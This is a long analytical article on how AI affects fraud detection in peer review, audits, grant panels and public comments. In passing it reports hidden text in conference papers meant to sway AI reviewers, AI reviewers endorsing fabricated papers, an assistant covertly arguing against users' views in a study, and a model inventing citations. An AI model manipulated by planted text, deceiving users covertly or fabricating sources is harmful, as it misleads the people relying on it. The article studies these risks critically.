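Handing peer review to AI could make the problem worse. In tests reported in *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of wholly fabricated papers. They often recommended acceptance even after noting signs of misconduct, so they would be of little use as a safeguard. The 82% is the worst result from several set-ups with 2025 models, and no journal or conference was relying on these reviewers.

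### Reviewers use AI too

Many reviewers already use AI to write their reviews. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, analysed the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 of them (21%) as entirely AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half, according to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Authors appeared to rely on AI less than reviewers did, since 61% of the papers were mostly human-written. At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of reviews show some use of AI, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*.

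An AI-assisted review can still be good, particularly if the reviewer has read the paper and used AI to tidy the prose. But Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-written reviews at *Organization Science* said more about theory and less about data than human reviews did. Invented or selectively reported results are problems with data, so these reviews say less about the part of a paper where fraud would be. Dahl points out that carelessness by authors and reviewers can combine, because an invented reference may go unnoticed if an overworked reviewer has AI read the paper. Authors can also exploit reliance on AI reviewers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that some papers at ICML 2025, another large conference, contained hidden text meant to win favourable AI reviews.

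ICLR responded by enforcing rules it had already announced. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of AI and answer for its mistakes. The organisers used detectors only to pick out suspicious papers and reviews, and took action only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. Reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected. ICLR also asked authors to report bad reviews confidentially, since they have good reason to challenge false ones.

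In 2026, ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. It did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers of their own. The conference rejected those 497 papers, around 2% of submissions.

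The organisers hid marks in the papers rather than use ordinary AI-text detectors. The marks would leave recognisable traces in a review written by a chatbot, and a person checked each match. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review, which made the severe penalty defensible. However, the method catches only the most careless reviewers, such as those who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and most of the reviewing happened after the method became public, so the true number of violations is probably higher than 795. The ICML figure isn't comparable with the 21% at ICLR, where AI use was allowed if disclosed.

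ICML could punish reviewers because they wanted something from the conference. A journal whose reviewers work as a favour has much less power over them, and may lose more of them if it treats them harshly.

### Bans and demands for evidence

arXiv has chosen to punish authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with indisputable evidence that the authors didn't check what an AI had written. Examples include invented references and a chatbot's remarks left in the text. In such a case, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper." After the ban, arXiv will take the author's work only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. It had already restricted review papers in computer science, after what it called an "unmanageable influx", according to Semafor's *AI-generated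 papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026).

The ban addresses a real weakness, which is that submitting to arXiv is free and authors used to lose very little when moderators rejected a paper. A year's exclusion is a serious penalty in a field where people expect to read new work on arXiv first. Honest authors run little risk because they can look up their own references before submitting. The ban may fall most heavily on beginners. In Zhao and colleagues' data, senior authors whose arXiv papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

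The ban will be less effective against deliberate fraud, because a competent paper mill can check its references too. It also depends on arXiv noticing the evidence, and moderators were missing nearly four in five invented references before the ban. The requirement that follows the ban sends authors to journals and conferences, which leave most invented references in place. Software could do much of the checking, and Topaz's team wants publishers to run automatic reference checks before review.

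Other proposals would give reviewers more than the finished paper. Luo, Tang and colleagues want journals to require original, uncropped images and check the files' metadata. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that anyone submitting AI-generated research also provide the code and complete logs. Access to these raised their AI auditor's accuracy from chance to about 75%. The author still supplies this material, so a determined fraudster could fake it. But the raw data, logs and original images must all agree with each other, so faking them consistently is harder than producing a convincing paper. Somebody also has to examine the extra material, and reviewers are already short of time.

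Gartenberg and colleagues doubt that technical tools, disclosure rules or bans will be enough. They would rather change what universities reward, so that academics gain less from publishing many papers. That would reduce the motive for paper mills, formulaic studies and hasty AI drafts, but no journal can make that change alone. One reader of Dahl's article instead suggested light checks for most papers and full peer review only for those whose reliability matters most.

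### Does later research do the real checking?

A defender of the current system could reply that the main safeguard has always been later research rather than peer review. Other scientists test a claim when they try to repeat it or build on it, and they gradually stop citing work that doesn't hold up. On this view, a worthless paper that nobody uses does little damage. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argued that most published findings were probably wrong long before AI could write a paper, and noted that later evidence sometimes refutes them. If that is even partly right, science has been making progress without a reliable filter at publication.

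Retractions give this reply some support. Richardson and colleagues compared several neighbouring areas of biology and found that journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, but up to about 4% a year in some areas of RNA research, particularly work on cancer. Corrections of ordinary errors were about equally common in every area, so readers don't seem to have neglected any of them. The difference may be because many laboratories use CRISPR every day and would soon notice a false claim about it. The study didn't test this, and another possibility is that mills prefer topics that suit a template.

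The reply is much weaker for papers that nobody tries to repeat. Repeating an experiment can take months, so scientists do it mainly for results they need. Citation is not much of a check either, since the spread of invented references shows that some authors cite papers they haven't read. Even when someone finds a problem, journals often do nothing. They had retracted only about a third of the papers with duplicated images, and 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's team flagged remained uncorrected when he spoke to ThePrint.

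Doctors may act on a paper's findings before anyone has tried to replicate them. Topaz warns that the people who write clinical guidelines have no way of knowing that a cited study does not exist. In his audit, review articles, which many readers rely on to summarize the evidence, were 57% more likely than other papers to contain an invented reference.

Checks after publication also come too late to deter many authors. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, written them for others or had others write for them. A doctor who needs a publication to be promoted benefits as soon as a journal accepts the paper. Another laboratory may fail to repeat the result five years later, but the doctor loses something only if the journal retracts the paper and the employer notices.

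## Can auditors still rely on the documents they are shown?

Auditors, like peer reviewers, judge an account written by someone who wants it accepted. But they can demand the records behind a figure and ask banks, customers and suppliers whether those records are right. How well an audit resists forgery depends mainly on how often auditors ask these outsiders and whether the answers reach them without passing through the client.

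### How auditors gather evidence

The table ranks four common audit tests by how much they depend on papers the client supplies, with the most dependent first.

| Test | Example | Dependence on the client's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Adding up the list of unpaid customer bills | Total. It finds arithmetic errors, but invented figures can add up correctly. |
| Inspecting documents | Comparing a recorded sale with the invoice and shipping note | High. Some of these papers began outside the company, but the client usually hands over the copy. |
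| Observation | Watching staff count the stock in a warehouse | Low, though the auditor sees only one day and the client usually knows the date. |
| Direct confirmation | Asking a bank what an account holds | Very low, if the auditor finds the bank's contact details and gets the reply without the client's help. |

Auditors apply these tests only to a sample, which limits all of them. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 invoices are fake and the auditor picks 60 at random. The sample has a 71% chance of including at least one fake. If the auditor can recognise only one fake in ten by looking, the chance of catching any is about 11%. If the auditor checks each sampled invoice against outside records, and this exposes nine fakes in ten, the chance rises to 67%. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on large and risky items, but they usually choose those items from a list that the client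 also supplied.

### What auditors must do about authenticity

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. Under ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, auditors must consider how reliable each piece of information is. Evidence from an independent outside source generally counts as more reliable than the company's own documents.

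The board's fraud standard, ISA 240, used to let auditors "accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. A revised version omits this sentence. According to IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised version applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies with calendar-year accounts will first be audited under it for 2027.

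Commenters on the draft disagreed about the deletion, according to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). Accounting firms feared that readers would think auditors' duties had grown, while regulators wanted the IAASB to remove the same idea from ISA 200 too, which covers the overall aims of an audit. ISA 200 still contains the sentence. The Public Interest Oversight Board, which supervises the standard-setters, welcomed a plan to replace it with wording that expects auditors to do some work on authenticity (PIOB, 2026). That change is part of a wider revision of ISA 500, which is open for comment until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*). The IAASB hopes to finish the revision in late 2027 (*Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

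Under the new ISA 240, auditors still don't have to design tests to look for fake documents. They have to investigate only when something leads them to believe a document isn't authentic. The board that wrote the standard also refused to require a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones. American rules are similar. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents.

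Auditors have good reasons not to check every document for forgery. They can't search offices or seize papers. Accounting Today's *Auditing in the age of AI fakes*, an opinion article, argues that an audit would risk becoming unworkable if every digital file needed deep validation. It suggests using software to pick out the riskiest 2–5% of documents. Asking the bank is also a much better check than studying a bank statement for signs of tampering.

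Auditors' duty to investigate begins when something looks wrong, so a convincing fake does not trigger it. Software that searches for unusual transactions can also miss a forged transaction that looks ordinary. Auditors therefore need to do some outside checks even when nothing seems suspicious.

Under ISA 505, auditors who seek confirmation directly from third parties must control the process by choosing whom to ask, sending the request and receiving the reply themselves. But the international standards don't require a bank confirmation in every audit. The PCAOB's new standard, AS 2310, is stricter. For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors must normally confirm cash held by third parties or check it directly in the third party's records. The IAASB is revising ISA 505 but doesn't expect to finish until early 2028.

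### Parmalat and Wirecard

Two of Europe's largest accounting scandals involved false evidence about bank balances, produced without AI. Parmalat, an Italian food group, claimed that a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held about €3.95 billion at Bank of America. The subsidiary's auditors had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. In December 2003 the bank announced that the account didn't exist and the letter was forged. The auditors had reportedly sent their confirmation request through Parmalat's own post, which gave the company a chance to interfere with it.

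Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts that a trustee managed for it in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied for more than three years on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of getting account information directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, said the documents showing the balances were false. EY refused to approve Wirecard's financial statements, and the company filed for insolvency a week later.

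In both audits, the auditors received what looked like outside confirmation, but the company or its associates could influence it. The deception ended quickly once a bank replied directly. A cheaper forged letter would hardly have changed the decision to commit either fraud, as the cost model implies for frauds this large.

### What does AI add?

AI can produce large sets of documents that agree with one another. This could help large frauds in a way that has little to do with cost, because auditors often discover a false entry when a date or total in one document conflicts with another. Jogani, in *Audit in an AI World*, warns that a model can now produce a bank statement whose transactions match a fictitious balance. He works for Thomson Reuters, which sells an electronic confirmation service, so he has an interest in auditors distrusting emailed letters and screenshots. The Wirecard case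 suggests he is right about the risk, whether or not auditors need his company's product.

Fraudsters can also use AI to impersonate the person an auditor would call to check a document. Jogani describes a finance employee in Hong Kong who joined a video call in January 2024 with what appeared to be his chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, and he sent the fraudsters about $25.6 million. An auditor who called a "banker" on a number supplied by the client could be fooled in the same way. Esther Mallowah of the ICAEW, an English professional body for accountants, says in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that auditors may have to be present when a client generates key evidence.

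The most important change may be that a fraud needs fewer accomplices. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, had to employ 15 people full-time to create fake account statements, according to American Banker's *'This is an arms race'*. AI could do most of that work, leaving fewer people who might expose the fraud. In a 2024 survey of cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips first exposed 43% of frauds and external auditors only 3%. These shares may not hold for large accounting frauds, because the survey relied on cases that the association's members had investigated, and most of those were thefts from employers. Accomplices also can't be relied on to report a fraud, since none of Madoff's staff exposed him. Still, the revised ISA 240 requires auditors to understand a client's whistleblower programme, and such programmes are less useful if only the fraudster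 knows about the fraud.

### How common are AI-made receipts and invoices?

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell software for managing expenses and detecting fraud. AppZen said AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. Ramp said its software had flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices within 90 days. In a survey by Medius, about 30% of finance professionals in the United States and Britain reported a rise in fake receipts after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

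These companies benefit if customers are worried, and none of the figures measures how much fraud there is. AppZen's 14% is a share of the fakes it caught, so it leaves out any that fooled AppZen. It would also rise if people switched from photo-editing software to AI to fake receipts, even if the number of fakes stayed the same. Ramp's $1 million is a tiny part of the tens of billions of dollars it handles each year. Medius's figure comes from asking people for their impressions.

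Jogani, citing his own company's research, says that AI plays a part in almost 43% of the fraud attempts that financial institutions detect, and that 29% of those succeed. The first figure covers only detected fraud, and attacking a bank is different from giving an auditor false evidence.

Independent evidence is limited. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, said banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in identity documents, but it gave no total. The people who handle documents describe a smaller change than the vendors do. The chief executive of MHA, a British accounting firm, told City AM that it had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data, but that finance teams were now using AI to draft explanations and technical papers. Bankwell, a small American bank, told American Banker that it had seen no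 huge spike in AI fakes, although fraudulent documents in general had improved over the past couple of years.

Both firms can count only the forgeries they notice, so their reports don't show that AI forgery is rare. But the overall pattern fits the cost model's prediction. An employee who wants an extra $200 can now make a plausible dinner receipt in seconds, while the effort of faking one might once have deterred them. This is mostly a problem for the employer, because a false restaurant bill is usually far too small to affect an auditor's opinion, whereas a false bank balance can ruin a company.

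### Following one fake invoice

Suppose a manufacturer records buying a packing machine for €240,000, but the machine doesn't exist and an executive has taken the money. The auditor's sample includes the invoice, an AI-made fake with no visible faults.

1. The auditor asks for the purchase order. It matches the invoice, but that proves little because the executive could have created both. The ordering system's own log is more useful, since it may show that someone entered the order after the date on the invoice.
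2. The warehouse has a delivery record, which the client also controls. The haulage company would have its own record of the trip. The auditor can also go to the factory and ask to see the machine.
3. The bank shows the auditor, without going through the client, which account received the €240,000.
4. The auditor finds the supplier's contact details independently and asks whether it sold this machine and which bank account it uses. The supplier has no record of the sale, and the account belongs to someone else.

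The invoice, purchase order and warehouse record could all agree and still be false, because one person could have produced all three. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent. If checking with the bank and checking with the supplier each had a 70% chance of exposing the fraud, and failed for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 9% of the time, however realistic the invoice looked.

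Checking a document with an outside party can fail if that party is an accomplice. A real supplier might confirm a false sale in return for a share of the money, and Wirecard's supposed trustee was outside the company but not independent of the fraud. The check also helps only if someone carries it out, and auditors may never sample a €240,000 purchase at a very large company.

Sometimes nobody can confirm that a document is genuine, as when a new bank customer presents a utility bill. Peter Tapling, a consultant, told American Banker that no shared database shows whether the account number on such a bill is real. Bankwell instead checks whether the customer's identity, device and transaction history fit together. This follows the same logic as the invoice example but relies on weaker sources.

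### When the evidence is a screenshot

Security auditors often have fewer outside sources to check with than financial auditors do. A bank can confirm a company's cash balance, for example, but not that every employee's laptop is encrypted. Companies that hold other businesses' data are often expected to have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security measures. The report isn't a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) points out, although customers often treat it as one. The company pays for the audit and supplies the evidence, much of it written policies and screenshots of settings.

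Software companies now sell platforms that collect this evidence and prepare much of the paperwork. In February 2026, accountants who do this work warned that promises of faster and cheaper reports threatened the credibility of SOC audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026).

Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, promised to use AI to get companies through security audits in days. In March, an anonymous former client, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and giving clients fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. The accusation rests partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts. Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client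 had described its own systems.

All 259 drafts that covered security over a period of time also reported no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. That would be unlikely even if each company had only a 1% chance of a significant staff change during the period, since the chance that none of the 259 had one would then be about 7%.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusations. The company says it only prepares drafts, using templates that auditors provide, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It says overlapping language is normal because companies follow the same frameworks, and that the ready-made minutes were starting points for clients to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik alleged that an attacker had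 bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and run a smear campaign. He also apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting automation that interacts with audit work.

Delve's explanation fits much of the shared wording, since companies with similar controls will describe them similarly. It fits the identical results less well, because a result should come from a test. But the leaked files were drafts, so they don't show what the auditors checked before signing the final versions. While that question was still open, the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and several well-known clients announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according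 to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

AI may have had little to do with the problem, since copying the same conclusion into several hundred documents doesn't require it. DeepDelver says the product was mostly forms and templates, with almost no real AI. Delve disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests.

The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has since tightened its supervision of firms that do this work, without naming Delve. US accounting firms must let other accountants inspect samples of their work, which is called peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports new guidance that inspecting one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, they may compare about five reports from different partners at the firm. Reports with identical risk assessments,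 sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. The change is sensible because, as with the formulaic health papers, a single report can look sound when the fault is visible only across several.

### Does it matter more who pays?

The alleged failure at Delve would have required auditors willing to sign without testing. Auditors have a reason to be lenient because their clients pay them, and a client who wants a quick pass can switch to another auditor. Compliance platforms that send auditors a steady supply of customers create a further conflict of interest. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns that independence is at risk if a deal with a platform limits an auditor's freedom to set the scope of the work, obtain evidence or report problems.

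The best test of how incentives affect auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

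The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The repeat measurements could explain much of it. The auditors also checked pollution rather than company accounts, and financial auditors face more regulation and larger penalties. In Britain, the regulator fined the four biggest accounting firms more than £154 million over five years, before discounts, according to City AM. But the auditors in Gujarat measured pollution themselves, so they didn't need a better way to detect forged papers. Many reported inaccurate readings even though they already had accurate ones or could get them.

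Most auditors are honest, and better fakes can deceive them. This is a concern when the evidence consists of screenshots, internal approvals or contracts between related companies, because there may be no independent source to ask. It is less of a concern for bank balances, which an auditor can confirm directly with the bank, as Wirecard's auditor could have done for years.

On current evidence, the fact that clients pay their auditors matters more than AI, although nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI forgeries. AI affects the number and quality of fakes that reach the auditor, while the auditor's incentives affect whether anyone makes the phone call that would expose them. The largest known failures happened because that call came too late. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because an auditor under pressure to finish quickly will more readily accept documents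 that agree on every detail.

It would be difficult to have investors and customers pay for audits in place of the client, because they are scattered and each would prefer someone else to pay. Customers can at least do some checking themselves. DeepDelver writes that many large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report, but stricter ones asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack on its systems). The company had never had one done, so it lost several deals despite already having a clean report from its auditor.

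## Can AI out-argue an expert panel?

A grant panel has to judge whether a proposed experiment will work before anyone has run it. Unlike an auditor, who can check a doubtful bank balance with the bank, the panel has to rely mostly on the applicant's own case.

Other expert bodies work in a similar way. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines hear from the company and the agency's staff, then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Groups that write clinical guidelines read the published research and decide what to recommend to doctors. Courts rely on an expert witness's judgment in much the same way, though the witness is one person rather than a panel.

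Forgery, such as invented trial data or a fabricated paper, can mislead any of these panels. An applicant can also out-argue a panel without stating anything false, by presenting only the most favourable early results or describing a weak design confidently, and looking up the facts wouldn't expose either tactic.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

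The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
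|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An average AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

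The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

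These participants had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes instead. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

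The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert assistant rarely had the chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in that group.

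Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots can't make people sit through an argument. This limit doesn't protect grant panels, whose reviewers have agreed to read each application assigned to them. The fading of persuasive effects doesn't help much either, since the panel votes within weeks of reading.

### Are specialists harder to persuade?

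Nobody seems to have tested whether AI can talk a deliberating panel of specialists into a decision that the evidence doesn't support. Both studies used members of the public, who decided alone about policies that informed people disagree on. Changing someone's mind about basic income is very different from persuading a biochemist to accept a badly designed experiment.

Weak evidence suggests that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the better-informed group was a quarter of a survey sample, not a panel of specialists, and the figures compare AI with human persuaders rather than measuring how far each group moved. The Arizona judge's reaction to the synthetic victim video showed that professional experience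 isn't complete protection.

The format of a grant application should also limit what AI can do, because the length is restricted and the text can't be adjusted in reply to a sceptical reader. Similar limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, so AI may add little for an applicant who already argues superbly. But most applicants don't argue that well, and an AI that can match elite debaters at human length could greatly help someone with a weak project and mediocre writing skills.

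The closest thing to a direct test on specialists is *IdeaTaste* (2026), which collected more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents in four areas of computing. Experts compared AI proposals with research papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. On average, then, good presentation didn't hide weaker ideas from careful expert readers. But the agents were trying to propose good research, not to persuade a doubtful reviewer.

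Discussion could help a panel, because a member who has spotted a flaw can explain it to everyone else. But most members of an NIH panel have only skimmed the application, so if the two or three who read it properly are persuaded, they may persuade the rest.

### More applications and less discussion

Experts need time to judge whether a persuasive argument is sound, and panels are getting less time. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, an Australian researcher describes producing a nearly finished medical research grant application in two hours. The researcher gave an AI tool the funder's criteria, advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a failed proposal, then used about 20 more prompts to make small improvements. The researcher thought the result could win funding with a bit of polishing.

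After some researchers submitted more than 40 applications in one round, NIH (2025) limited each lead researcher to six per calendar year, effective 25 September 2025. NIH's stated reason was that rapid bulk submission unfairly strains its review system. Under the same policy, NIH refuses applications that AI has substantially developed because it does not consider them the applicant's original ideas. If NIH discovers the AI use after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant. Reviewers may not use AI to write their critiques, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

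Applications have reached record numbers despite the cap. NIH reviewed 33,640 for its May 2026 funding round, the most ever at that point. In September, before the small-business deadlines, it already had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026).

NIH panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings, instead of about half. With 35,000 applications, that is roughly 10,500 to 12,250 rather than 17,500. The change began as an emergency measure after the government shutdown of autumn 2025, which cancelled more than 370 review meetings covering over 24,000 applications (Reed, 2025, *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*). NIH has kept the lower share because of the number of applications.

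Under this system, the panel doesn't discuss applications in the middle third, but they can still win funding. Only the three reviewers who write critiques have to be convinced. Flooding can therefore make it easier to out-argue the panel, because a weak application that AI lifts from the bottom third to the middle could be funded without any debate.

The cap affects few researchers, so the total would probably have been similar without it. AI may have contributed to the increase, but so may a fall in NIH awards, because researchers who miss out often apply again. The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a policy briefing for medical imaging researchers, cites an analysis showing that NIH awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office.

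Applications to other funders have also risen steeply. Compared with 2022, applications to 12 funders in six countries were 17% higher in 2024 and 57% higher in 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, which implies growth of about a third from 2024 to 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, think AI played a significant part but accept there could be other explanations.

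AI's share of the growth in applications is hard to isolate, as the Marie Curie figure shows. The 2025 call drew 17,066 applications, of which 9.6% succeeded, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026). But the EU had been advertising the fellowships to researchers affected by American funding cuts and immigration policy, and Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives this as the likely cause of the high number of applications. In Britain, applications to the main public funder have risen by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, so some of that growth probably predates chatbots.

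*When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 20% of Marie Curie proposals used to score below the 70% quality threshold, and only about 5% do now. Panels have to turn down 90% of proposals, so the threshold now accounts for few of the rejections. AI improves the worst proposals but not the best, which makes them harder to tell apart. Rees calls this "quality compression" in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

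Suppose the apparent quality of proposals has a standard deviation of 10 points, and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so differences in apparent quality account for 100 of every 125 units of variance in the scores, or 80%. If AI halves those differences and reviewers' errors stay the same size, the share drops to 50%, and the errors affect the ranking as much as apparent quality does. The Marie Curie scores could also have risen because the EU attracted stronger applicants, in which case the panels would have a harder choice but AI wouldn't be the cause.

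Some panels are coping with heavier workloads. The European Research Council (ERC) has 91 panels that normally handle 50 to 150 proposals each. Some have recently had more than 250, but reviewers told Science|Business that they were managing. These panels also interview shortlisted applicants, who have to defend the proposal themselves. Limiting demand has been politically harder. *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* (Grove, 2026) reports that the ERC proposed restrictions on reapplying and quickly withdrew them after criticism.

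Rees and Wilsdon say that funders can't enforce bans on AI-written applications and that detectors accuse too many innocent people. They would rather funders gave more weight to what applicants have already achieved. A track record is harder to fake than a good proposal, but Rees and Wilsdon acknowledge the danger that this favours established researchers.

### Mass-produced comments to regulators

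American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant points. The comments aren't votes, so a million copies of one letter should count for no more than the argument in it, but somebody still has to find the useful comments among the rest.

People were faking public comments on a mass scale before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million using simple software.

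Staff can group identical letters and read one of each, but this is much less useful when AI can word every letter differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments the government received. When he asked people to distinguish these comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

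There is no good count of how common this is today. A White House proposal to change federal grant rules drew more than 500,000 comments in 2026, according to The Academy, but that doesn't show that AI wrote many of them, because thousands of research organisations stood to lose money and were urging people to object. An online dashboard sorts the comments released so far and picks out form letters, but it would miss any that AI had reworded.

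### Expert advice with invented references

In two cases, expert advice contained invented references. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against political deepfakes. The state hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies online deception, to explain the technology to the court. His declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

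The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that one reference looked like an AI hallucination, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). Hancock had used GPT-4o to help with a draft and typed "[cite]" where he meant to add sources later. The model filled the gaps with invented citations, and he didn't notice them, according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025). He still believed the statements these citations were meant to support, and one of the citations should have been to his own article.

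In January 2025 the judge excluded the expert's whole declaration, writing that the fake sources had shattered his credibility with the court, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). She added that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI.

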